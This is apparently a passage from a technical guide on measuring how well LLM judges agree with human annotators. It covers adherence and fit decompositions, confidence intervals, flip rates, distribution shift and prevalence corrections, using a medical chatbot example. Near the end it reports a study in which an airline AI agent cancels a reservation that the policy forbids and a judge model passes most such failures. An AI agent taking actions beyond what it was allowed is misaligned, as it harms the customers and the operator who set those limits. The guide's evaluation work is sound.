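When a pass-or-fail judge departs from the rule, it loses a match with the human annotators if the rule was right and gains one if the rule was wrong. So if task alignment is higher than criterion fit, more than half of the judge's departures were on items where the rule was wrong. The judge may be using knowledge that the rule leaves out, and forcing it to follow the rule more closely would lower its accuracy.

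The labels alone don't show whether the five gains came from medical knowledge or from misreading, but the judge's explanations may help. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check explanations in tests where one of two answers contains a planted error. An explanation counts as correct only if it identifies that error. Pointing out a different error, or remarking generally that the other answer is more accurate, doesn't count. The company could likewise check whether the explanations in its five cases mention a relevant medical fact.

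The judge may also have reached some of its verdicts for the wrong reason on the 290 replies where everything agrees. *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* raises this possibility about ordinary validation, and F can't rule it out either, because both compare only final decisions.

### What F and S show without the joint counts

A developer may know F and S but not p. This can happen when one team tests the judge against literal labels and another compares the rule with clinicians' labels on different replies. If F and S both hold for the same kind of reply, they still limit the range of possible values for task alignment.

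The share p can't be larger than F or S, since it is part of both. It also can't be smaller than F + S − 1, because two groups that cover 95% and 80% of the replies have to overlap on at least 75%. If F + S is less than 1, the minimum is zero. Substituting these limits into the formula for A gives

|F + S − 1| ≤ A ≤ 1 − |F − S|

For the company, A must lie between 0.75 and 0.85. It is 0.75 (285 matches) if all 19 slips occur on replies where the rule was right, and 0.85 (323 matches) if they all occur on replies where the rule was wrong.

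To get a single estimate, one has to assume how the two kinds of error are related. If the judge is equally likely to break the rule whether the rule is right or wrong, the errors are independent, p equals F × S, and

A = FS + (1 − F)(1 − S)

This gives 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77, close to the actual accuracy of 0.776. The company's judge broke the rule on 5 of the 76 replies where the rule was wrong (6.6%) and on 14 of the 304 where the rule was right (4.6%). The difference is too small to show that the judge tends to break the rule more often when the rule is wrong.

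The estimate can be much worse for other judges:

| F | S | Lowest possible A | A if errors are independent | Highest possible A | F × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% | 90.3% |
| 95% | 80% | 75% | 77% | 85% | 76% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 52% | 100% | 36% |

When F and S are both at least 50%, the gap between the limits is twice the smaller error rate. If either the judge or the rule is nearly perfect, the developer can predict task alignment fairly well. If both are right 80% of the time, agreement with people could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

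Independence is doubtful in practice. A judge with medical knowledge may depart from the rule mainly when the rule gives a bad answer, which raises A above the estimate. A falls below the estimate if the judge tends to misread replies that the rule handles correctly, such as long ones that advise seeing a doctor near the end. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges grading the same items, which together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. That result doesn't measure how a judge's errors relate to its rule's errors, but it is a reason to count the four cells when the labels are available.

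#### When better adherence doesn't help

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, treats the judge model's tendencies and the scoring prompt's design as separate sources of failure, and warns that fixing one leaves the other in place. Under the formula for independent errors, the benefit of fixing one can also depend on the other. Each extra percentage point of adherence (F) changes task alignment by 2S − 1 points, and each extra point of fit (S) changes it by 2F − 1 points.

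At the company's values, raising adherence by one point raises accuracy by 0.6 points, and raising fit by one point raises it by 0.9. If the rule were right only half the time, better adherence would not improve accuracy, and if the rule were usually wrong, better adherence would make the judge agree with people less often.

### Why multiplying F by S doesn't give accuracy

If the errors are independent, F × S estimates p, the share of replies on which the judge follows the rule and the rule is right, so that all three decisions agree. It leaves out the replies where two errors cancel. The difference is small for the company (76% compared with 77.6%), but with two labels and rates of 60%, the product is 36% while the expected agreement is 52%.

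Multiplying "instruction following" by task alignment is correct if instruction following means the valid-verdict rate, but not if it means criterion adherence. The company could easily miss the mistake, because both rates happen to be 95% and both calculations give 73.75%.

If adherence were 80% instead, but the judge still returned 380 verdicts and matched the clinicians on 295, its overall accuracy would still be 73.75%. Multiplying adherence by task alignment, however, would give 62.1%. Task alignment already reflects any misapplication of the rule that changed a match into a mismatch or the reverse, so multiplying by adherence penalizes the judge a second time. It even penalizes the judge for misapplications that led to the clinicians' answer.

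### More than two labels

With three or more labels, two errors don't have to cancel, because a verdict can differ from both the literal label and the human label. Only some of the replies in the bottom-right cell are then matches, so

p ≤ A ≤ 1 − F − S + 2p

Without p, the upper limit on A is the same as for two labels, but the lower limit is the larger of F + S − 1 and zero. A choice between two answers also has three labels if the judge may declare a tie.

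A simple model shows how much the number of labels matters. Suppose there are k labels, the two kinds of error are independent, and a judge that misapplies the rubric is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong labels. Then

A = FS + (1 − F)(1 − S)/(k − 1)

On a five-point scale, with F = 0.95 and S = 0.80, this gives 76.25% instead of 77%. Mistakes on real scales tend to land on neighboring scores, so errors may cancel more often than the formula predicts, and counting the matches directly is safer.

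#### When the rubric doesn't give an answer

The calculation also needs a literal label for every item, which some rubrics can't supply. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone asking how to get to campus. One answer names two options and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and is shorter. Each does better on two of the four criteria. Either answer can win by 0.70 to 0.30, depending on the weights. The rubric doesn't specify weights, so there is no literal label to compare with the judge's choice.

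To see what judges do in such cases, the researchers gave six open-weight models the exact result on each of five criteria, so the models didn't have to read the answers. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The models had to use one label if the answers were equal on every criterion and another if the criteria conflicted. The researchers also prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting.

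All six models were right on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, there were 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times. In all of them, the chosen answer was better on more criteria, which matches the banned majority rule.

In a separate test, three models with reasoning on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments, so this error is largely avoidable when the prompt specifies how to handle conflicts. Reasoning doesn't help if the prompt leaves that out. On full answers with no stated trade-off, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating the assumption it needed in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

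For a rubric with several criteria, the company should therefore let its readers mark R as undetermined. It can then calculate F and S on the remaining items and report agreement on the undetermined ones separately. Suppose a rubric determines the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs, and the judge agrees with the human annotators on 60 of those and on 20 of the other 30. Overall agreement is 80%, but a quarter of the matches are on pairs where the rubric doesn't favor either answer.

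### A published scheme that keeps the parts separate

There is no standard formula for combining a judge's instruction following with its task alignment. The scheme in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* comes close to measuring the pair, though it uses other names and doesn't merge them into one score. It has three parts:

- **Specification support:** whether the rubric justifies the verdict under every set of weights it allows.
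- **Explicit completion:** whether the evaluator states any extra assumption used to settle a conflict.
- **Target agreement:** whether the verdict matches the person whose judgment it is meant to represent.

Specification support is similar to criterion adherence, but it also covers cases where the correct answer is to name no winner. Target agreement is the same as task alignment.

Pan and colleagues show why one can't replace the other with an experiment that involves no LLM judge. They used MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons in which people scored answers on separate criteria and also gave an overall preference. A program picked the better answer from the criterion scores, following the rule against naming a winner when the scores conflict. When it used a person's own scores, its choice contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When it used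 the average scores of other people, the figure was 28.8%.

The increase came from the criterion scores, because the program followed the same rule perfectly both times. Using one other person's scores produced a similar increase, so averaging wasn't the cause. Following the rule perfectly can therefore still leave a lot of disagreement when people judge the individual criteria differently.

The scheme also measures coverage, the share of items on which the evaluator names a winner. Multiplying coverage by the share of named winners that match the human label, with human ties counted as mismatches, gives the share of all items with a correct named winner. This is the closest the scheme comes to the product formula. The researchers report the two rates separately because not naming a winner may be correct when the rubric is incomplete. On HUMAINE, another set of human ratings, adding stated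 assumptions about the weights raised coverage by 2.5 percentage points. But 3.9% of the newly decided pairs contradicted the human preference, compared with 0.9% of pairs where one answer was at least as good on everything. Combining the rates into a single score would require choosing how many extra errors to accept for the extra coverage.

### Means and minimums

Some developers may still prefer an average of the valid-verdict rate and task alignment. The table compares the company's judge with two others. One often returns no verdict but is usually right when it returns one. The other always returns a verdict but is right only half the time.

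| | Company's judge | Often no verdict | Right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid-verdict rate | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Task alignment | 77.6% | 92.2% | 50% |
| Product (overall accuracy) | 73.75% | 73.75% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 86.3% | 86.1% | 75% |
| Harmonic mean | 85.4% | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Minimum | 77.6% | 80% | 50% |

The arithmetic mean gives 75% to a judge that is wrong on half the items, because it averages 50% accuracy with 100% correct formatting. The harmonic mean, 2xy / (x + y), gives more weight to the lower of two rates x and y and is zero if either is zero. It is still well above the actual accuracy of all three judges. The two means also rank the company's judge and the one with many missing verdicts in opposite orders, although both judges give the clinicians' answer on 295 of 400 replies. The minimum highlights the lower rate but would not change if the higher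 one fell from 100% to 80%.

A harmonic mean makes more sense when both rates matter and their product has no useful meaning. EvalGen, the tool that Shankar and colleagues built for choosing automatic checks, uses one for its alignment score. The score combines:

- **Coverage:** the share of outputs people marked as bad that the checks fail. (This is unrelated to coverage in the scheme above.)
- **False failure rate (FFR):** the share of outputs people marked as good that the checks fail.

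alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

When there are several checks, an output fails if it fails any one of them. Adding a check can therefore raise coverage but also the false failure rate. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the candidate check with the highest alignment score.

For the company's judge, coverage is its sensitivity to dangerous replies (60%), and 1 − FFR is its specificity (83.9%). The harmonic mean of the two, its EvalGen score, is 0.70, slightly below its balanced accuracy of 0.72. A judge that passes everything has an EvalGen score of 0 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so the harmonic mean makes a useless judge easier to spot.

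The EvalGen score can differ widely from F1, although Shankar and colleagues describe the two as very similar. F1 uses precision where EvalGen uses specificity, so F1 changes with the share of outputs that are bad. For the company's judge, F1 on FAIL is 0.59. If only 5% of replies were dangerous, with the same sensitivity and specificity, F1 would drop to 0.26 and the EvalGen score would stay at 0.70. The EvalGen score doesn't combine instruction following with task alignment, since both of its parts compare verdicts with human labels.

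An average is harder to interpret when it includes a measurement for which a higher value isn't clearly better. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge keeps its verdict when the prompt tells it to be conservative, neutral or permissive. A high figure may mean the item is clear-cut, or that the judge ignores the instruction. The study reports this figure separately from accuracy, which avoids rewarding a judge for ignoring its prompt.

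### Equal accuracy, different repairs

Judges with the same overall accuracy can need different repairs. All three judges in this table agree with the clinicians on 295 of 400 replies. The last three rows show how many replies each judge would get right after one repair.

| | Company's judge | Often no verdict | Misapplies a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid verdicts | 380 | 320 | 380 |
| Criterion adherence | 95% | 95.3% | 80% |
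| Criterion fit | 80% | 93.8% | 95% |
| Correct now | 295 | 295 | 295 |
| Correct if every output had a verdict | about 311 | about 369 | about 311 |
| Correct if the judge always followed its rule | 304 | 300 | 361 |
| Correct if the rule always matched the clinicians | 361 | 305 | 304 |

The company should rewrite its rule. A developer whose judge often returns no verdict should start by checking the output format, the parser and any refusals. The judge that misapplies a good rule needs a stronger model or clearer instructions. It has the same valid-verdict rate and task alignment as the company's judge, so a developer can tell which fix is needed only from the literal labels.

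The estimates assume that recovered verdicts would be right as often as the existing ones and that the judge would follow a new rule as well as the old one. Both assumptions may be too optimistic, so the estimates are more useful for choosing what to try first than for predicting the result.

Laddha and colleagues report a real pair of this kind. With the longer token limit, Qwen2.5-3B was right on 76.89% of all solutions and Qwen3-0.6B, the judge with many missing verdicts, on 76.37%. Among valid verdicts, Qwen3-0.6B was more accurate, at 80.1% compared with 77.0%. A better output format might therefore make Qwen3-0.6B more accurate overall. Qwen2.5-3B would gain almost nothing from the change because it already returned a verdict 99.8% of the time.

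#### Finding the weak part without literal labels

A developer without literal labels can vary one part of the judge and see how task alignment changes. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,147 pairs of answers. They kept each model and its settings fixed and had it choose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, or with one written by people. The people writing rubrics saw only the user's request, not the answers. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with model-written ones.

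That gap is strong evidence that the rubrics were limiting the judges' performance, but it doesn't measure criterion fit alone. A human-written rubric may also be easier to apply, which would raise adherence. *PReMISE* (2026) has the same problem with its "preference fit" measure, which tests whether a judge predicts human preferences better with a rubric than without it. A poor result could come from a bad rubric or from a judge that can't apply a good one.

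### What to publish with the accuracy figure

The company can report its overall accuracy of 73.75% first, then the counts used to calculate it: 20 replies without a verdict, and 290, 71, 14 and 5 in the four cells. Readers can then recalculate the valid-verdict rate, criterion adherence, criterion fit and task alignment.

These five counts don't show whether the judge's errors are missed dangers or false alarms. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends false-accept and false-reject rates for each line of a checklist, because a reliability figure for the whole rubric can't show where a judge goes wrong. For the company's single rule, it would be enough to split the four cells and the 20 replies without a verdict by whether the clinicians chose PASS or FAIL, which gives ten counts.

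## How far the accuracy figure can be relied on

The company's overall accuracy of 73.75% and task alignment of 77.6% come from one run of its judge on one sample of 400 replies. Another sample would have given slightly different figures, and a second run on the same replies might have too. A larger risk is that next month's replies will differ from the ones the clinicians labeled.

### Sampling error

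If the 400 replies are a random sample of the chatbot's traffic, a confidence interval shows how far the sample figure is likely to be from the figure for all the traffic. For a share p measured on n items, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The judge matched the human annotators on 295 of 380 replies, an accuracy of 77.6% ± 4.2 points, or about 73 to 82%. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many labeled replies.

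The interval is wider for rates based on fewer items. The judge's sensitivity of 60% was measured on 100 dangerous replies, so its interval runs from about 50 to 70%. The formula is also unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. If a judge caught all of 10 dangerous replies, the formula would give 100% ± 0. The Wilson interval, which handles such cases better, runs from 72 to 100%.

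Both intervals assume that the items are independent, which they aren't if several replies answer the same question. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested an LLM judge on 2,160 customer-service conversations between AI agents and a simulated customer, which covered only 90 tasks, each repeated 24 times. The judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on 56.2% of the conversations. The formula above would give an interval of about 54 to 58%. Im resampled whole tasks instead, because conversations about the same task tend to have similar results, and got 50 to 63%.

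### Comparing two judges on the same items

Suppose the company tries a second judge, which gives the clinicians' answer on 310 of the 400 replies, compared with 295 for the first. Because both judges graded the same replies, only those that one got right and the other got wrong can show which is better. An overlap between the intervals for their overall accuracy, 69 to 78% for the first and 73 to 82% for the second, doesn't mean the difference is due to chance, since an unusually hard sample would have lowered both scores.

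| | If the judges make similar mistakes | If they make different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 285 | 235 |
| Only the first judge right | 10 | 60 |
| Only the second judge right | 25 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 30 |
| p-value | 0.017 | 0.23 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which treats each reply in the two middle rows as a coin toss. If the judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 25 would occur less than 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 60 to 75 about 23% of the time. So the same lead of 15 replies is good evidence that one judge is better in the first case, but weak evidence in the second.

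Im measured a judge's agreement with human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Adding the company policy to the judge's prompt raised agreement from 58.4% to 62.2%. The intervals for the two figures, 48 to 69% and 53 to 72%, mostly overlap. But when Im compared the two versions of the prompt on the same conversations, the interval for the difference excluded zero, so the gain, though small, is unlikely to be due to chance.

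### Tuning on the test set

If the company uses the test replies to choose its prompt, the chosen prompt's score will tend to be too high, and a confidence interval doesn't correct for this. Suppose it tries ten prompts that all have a true task alignment of 77.6%. On 380 replies, sampling error alone gives the results a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If the ten results were independent, the best would be about 81% on average, even though no prompt is better than the others. In practice the prompts would share many mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller.

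The same thing happens more gradually when a developer reads the mismatches, rewrites the rule and tests it again on the same replies, because each round fits the prompt more closely to those replies. If the company has revised its prompt this way, it can move the old test replies to the development set and have the clinicians label new replies for testing.

### Running the judge again

A judge can change its verdict on the same input even if the developer fixes the model version and sets the temperature (the amount of randomness in word choice) to zero. Ayyagari (2026) measured this in *Pinned and Still Unstable* with four judges on Google's cloud platform. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on the same saved answers, so only the verdicts could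 vary.

The table gives the flip rate, which is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |

Most verdicts stayed the same across repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences that arise when servers process many requests together, but did not test this. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the platform may have reused some earlier outputs.

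The flips largely canceled out in the totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same five models at the top in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

Even for Gemini, sampling error limited the ranking more than flips did. Six of the nine pairs of neighboring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate even after Ayyagari averaged out the judge's variation. Running a judge ten times therefore doesn't make up for a small test set.

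With a flip rate of 5%, about 19 of the company's 380 verdicts would change in a second run. Each change gains or loses a match with the clinicians. If gains and losses are equally likely, the number of matches would typically shift by about four, or one percentage point. Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times and publishing the flip rate with an interval. If the company takes a majority vote over five runs in the test, it has to do the same in daily use, because a single run is a different and slightly noisier judge.

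Ayyagari also had to fix the output format before measuring flips. In a pilot study, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs had no readable verdict. Ayyagari attributes this to an unusually small allowance for reasoning, which made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. In the full study, the platform constrained each output to an explanation followed by A, B or tie, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. The 24% isn't typical of the model, but it shows how much a single setting can affect the valid-verdict rate.

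#### Random flips and real disagreement

Random flips can look like bias. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (2024) calls a judge's inconsistency on identical inputs "flipping noise" and reduces its effect on measures of position and length bias. Suppose a judge that must pick one of two answers changes its choice on 12% of pairs when the developer swaps their order, but also on 5% when nothing changes. If the flips are independent of the order, the swap itself accounts for

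(12% − 5%) / (1 − 2 × 5%) = 7.8%

The company can make a similar estimate for its mismatches with the clinicians. Suppose its judge has a settled verdict on each reply but gives the opposite one with probability e on any run. Two runs then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a flip rate of 5% means that e is about 2.6%. Without the flips, task alignment would be

(A − e) / (1 − 2e)

where A is the measured 77.6%. The result is about 79%, so removing the flips would fix only five or six of the 85 mismatches. This is rough, because real flips cluster on close calls instead of affecting every reply equally. But nearly all of the company's disagreements with the clinicians would probably remain however often it ran the judge.

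#### Stable but wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges that run on a local computer, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
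| Average offset from the human score | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The judge that was more consistent between runs was further from the human scores, so a developer can't use consistency as a substitute for human labels. Disagreement among people can't explain the low correlations with human scores, because the average correlation between the nine annotators' scores was 0.967. Both judges are small and old, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the results don't indicate how well a current judge would agree with people.

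### When the data change

Confidence intervals and repeated runs cover only replies like those in the test set. The judge may do worse on replies that differ from them, even in ways that shouldn't matter. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), judges changed some verdicts when the researchers changed only the style of the text. When the text was made more informal, a Llama judge changed about 12% of its verdicts and a GPT judge changed about 2%.

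Changes in content can lower agreement more. In their healthcare review, Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. A different balance of labels may explain part of the drop. Even so, someone who knew only the first figure would have expected much higher agreement on the altered concepts.

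A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* reports seven judges' accuracy on each type of planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on a hard set of 139 pairs, at 76.3%, but it scored 36.7% (interval 23 to 52%) on the 30 pairs where the worse answer left out an important qualification. Llama-3.3-70B was less accurate overall, at 68.3%, but scored 56.7% on the omissions. These omission figures are imprecise because they come from 30 pairs, but a company whose chatbot fails by leaving things out should test omissions separately before choosing a judge.

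The same study used JudgeBench-Pro, a benchmark of answer pairs with features added to mislead judges. Accuracy was lower than on the ordinary JudgeBench by an average of 10.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47.0 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdict between Ayyagari's runs, so its stability on identical inputs did not predict this drop.

The clinicians' experience may not help the company predict which replies the judge will find hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 judges with eight people who had rated the same news summaries. After allowing for each summary's quality and each rater's strictness, they looked for ratings still far from what their statistical model predicted. People and judges gave these unexpected ratings to largely different summaries, with a correlation of 0.145.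 A type of reply that clinicians find clear-cut may still be hard for the judge, so its error rate can change when the mix of replies changes.

#### A judge that passes nearly everything

A judge that works on chatbot replies may fail badly when it grades an AI agent's actions. In one of Im's conversations, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent canceled it even though the policy did not allow this. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

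Im and a colleague labeled 120 conversations, which Im weighted to represent all 2,160. By their labels, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. About 43% of all conversations were failures by the same labels, so the judge passed about 92% of the failures and failed about 3% of the successes. The judge was again very stable, giving the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations.

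### Correcting a reported failure rate

If sensitivity and specificity do carry over to new replies, the company can use them to estimate how many of those replies are dangerous. Let q be the share of valid verdicts that are FAIL and p the share of replies that clinicians would fail. Then

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the share of replies flagged minus the share that would be flagged if none were dangerous. The denominator is Youden's index.

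If the judge fails 700 of 2,000 new replies (35%) and has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83.9%, the formula gives a corrected failure rate of 0.189 / 0.439, or about 43%. Clinicians would probably fail about 860 of the replies. The correction is useful for tracking the chatbot, but it can't identify the dangerous replies that the judge passed, so it doesn't protect individual patients.

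#### The interval for a corrected rate

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges and adds intervals that cover uncertainty in both the new verdicts and the labeled items. If the two samples are separate, the standard error of p is approximately

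√(V_q + p² × V_sens + (1 − p)² × V_spec) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where each V is the squared standard error of that rate. For the company this is 6.1 points, so the estimate of 43% has an interval of 31 to 55%. An interval that ignored the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity would be much too narrow, at 38 to 48%.

Running the judge on more new replies would barely narrow the interval. Even with an unlimited number, it would be about 32 to 54%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 dangerous replies to measure sensitivity, so the company would reduce it more by having the clinicians label more replies from topics where failures are common.

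In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) computes intervals by bootstrapping instead. Fiedler repeatedly draws random samples, with replacement, from the labeled items and from the new verdicts, and recalculates the estimate each time. The middle 95% of these estimates form the interval. When comparing two systems on the same questions, Fiedler draws each question together with both systems' answers, which keeps the comparison paired.

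Correction works poorly when Youden's index is small, because the formula divides by it, so it is better to replace a judge with a very low index. Im's judge, for example, has an index of about 0.04 and would give a failure rate of 5% when the true rate was 43%. In principle the formula recovers the 43%, but it would give 54% if the measured specificity were one point too high, and 27% if it were one point too low.

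#### When the rates don't carry over

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new replies as on the labeled ones. If the judge's sensitivity on the new replies were 50% instead of 60%, the flagged share of 35% would imply a true rate of about 56%, not 43%. A wrong assumption usually gives a plausible number, but sometimes the result is clearly impossible. For example, if the judge flagged only 10% of new replies, the corrected rate would be negative, because the assumed false alarm rate is above 10%.

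Fiedler measured how much the rates can vary between the systems being graded. Two judges assessed two models' answers to exam questions, and the table gives Youden's index for each pairing of judge and model.

| Subject and judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
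| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far better at grading Qwen's answers than the other model's. Bias toward or against a judge's own model family can't fully explain this, because one of the judges, Mistral Large, is from a different family than either graded model. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of rates, one comparison favored the less accurate model with high confidence.

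In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared rates could also be worse than not correcting at all. When the two models' true accuracies differed by 5 points and the judge's index was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the difference between the raw verdicts.

Fiedler recommends using some human labels for each system to calculate the judge's index on that system, with an interval for the difference between systems. If that interval excludes zero, the company shouldn't share the rates across systems. If it includes zero, sharing them may still be wrong, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

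With new labels, the company can also use a different estimator, PPI++, which held up better in the simulations:

estimate = clinicians' failure rate on the labeled replies + λ × (judge's failure rate on the other replies − judge's failure rate on the labeled replies)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, and is smaller when the judge is less informative. Suppose clinicians mark 42% of a random sample of 200 new replies as failing, while the judge marks 33% of that sample and 35% of the remaining replies as failing. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 42% + 0.5 × (35% − 33%) = 43%. A poor judge adds little, but it can't distort the result as badly because the estimate starts from the clinicians' own labels.

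### When to validate again

The company has to validate the judge again whenever it changes the model, prompt or output settings, because the effect of such a change is hard to predict. In Im's results, adding the policy to the prompt barely affected GPT-4.1-mini, which still missed nearly all the forbidden database changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, caught all 11 forbidden changes in the labeled sample when given the policy, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct, up from 11 without the policy.

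Sometimes the provider forces a change of judge model. Ayyagari planned to test an older Gemini model, but Google's platform withdrew it during the study. The company using the judge should keep its labeled replies so it can test a replacement quickly.

The company also needs new labels when it updates the chatbot or when a new group of users starts using it, such as patients writing in another language. If the clinicians revise their definition of a dangerous omission, they have to relabel the test replies, but the company can reuse the judge's saved verdicts if the judge's prompt hasn't changed.

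Between full validations, the company can rerun the judge each month on the 380 saved replies that had valid verdicts, which needs no new labels. With a flip rate of 5%, it should expect about 19 flipped verdicts, so 60 would suggest that the model or its settings had changed.

The saved replies can't show a change in what patients ask or how the chatbot answers. To detect one, clinicians have to label a random sample of new replies, including ones the judge passed. Labeling fifty a month gives an interval of about ±12 points for task alignment, which is only precise enough to detect a large fall. Six months of labels combined give about ±5. Sensitivity takes longer to check because, if a quarter of replies are dangerous, fifty replies include only about 13 that the judge should catch.
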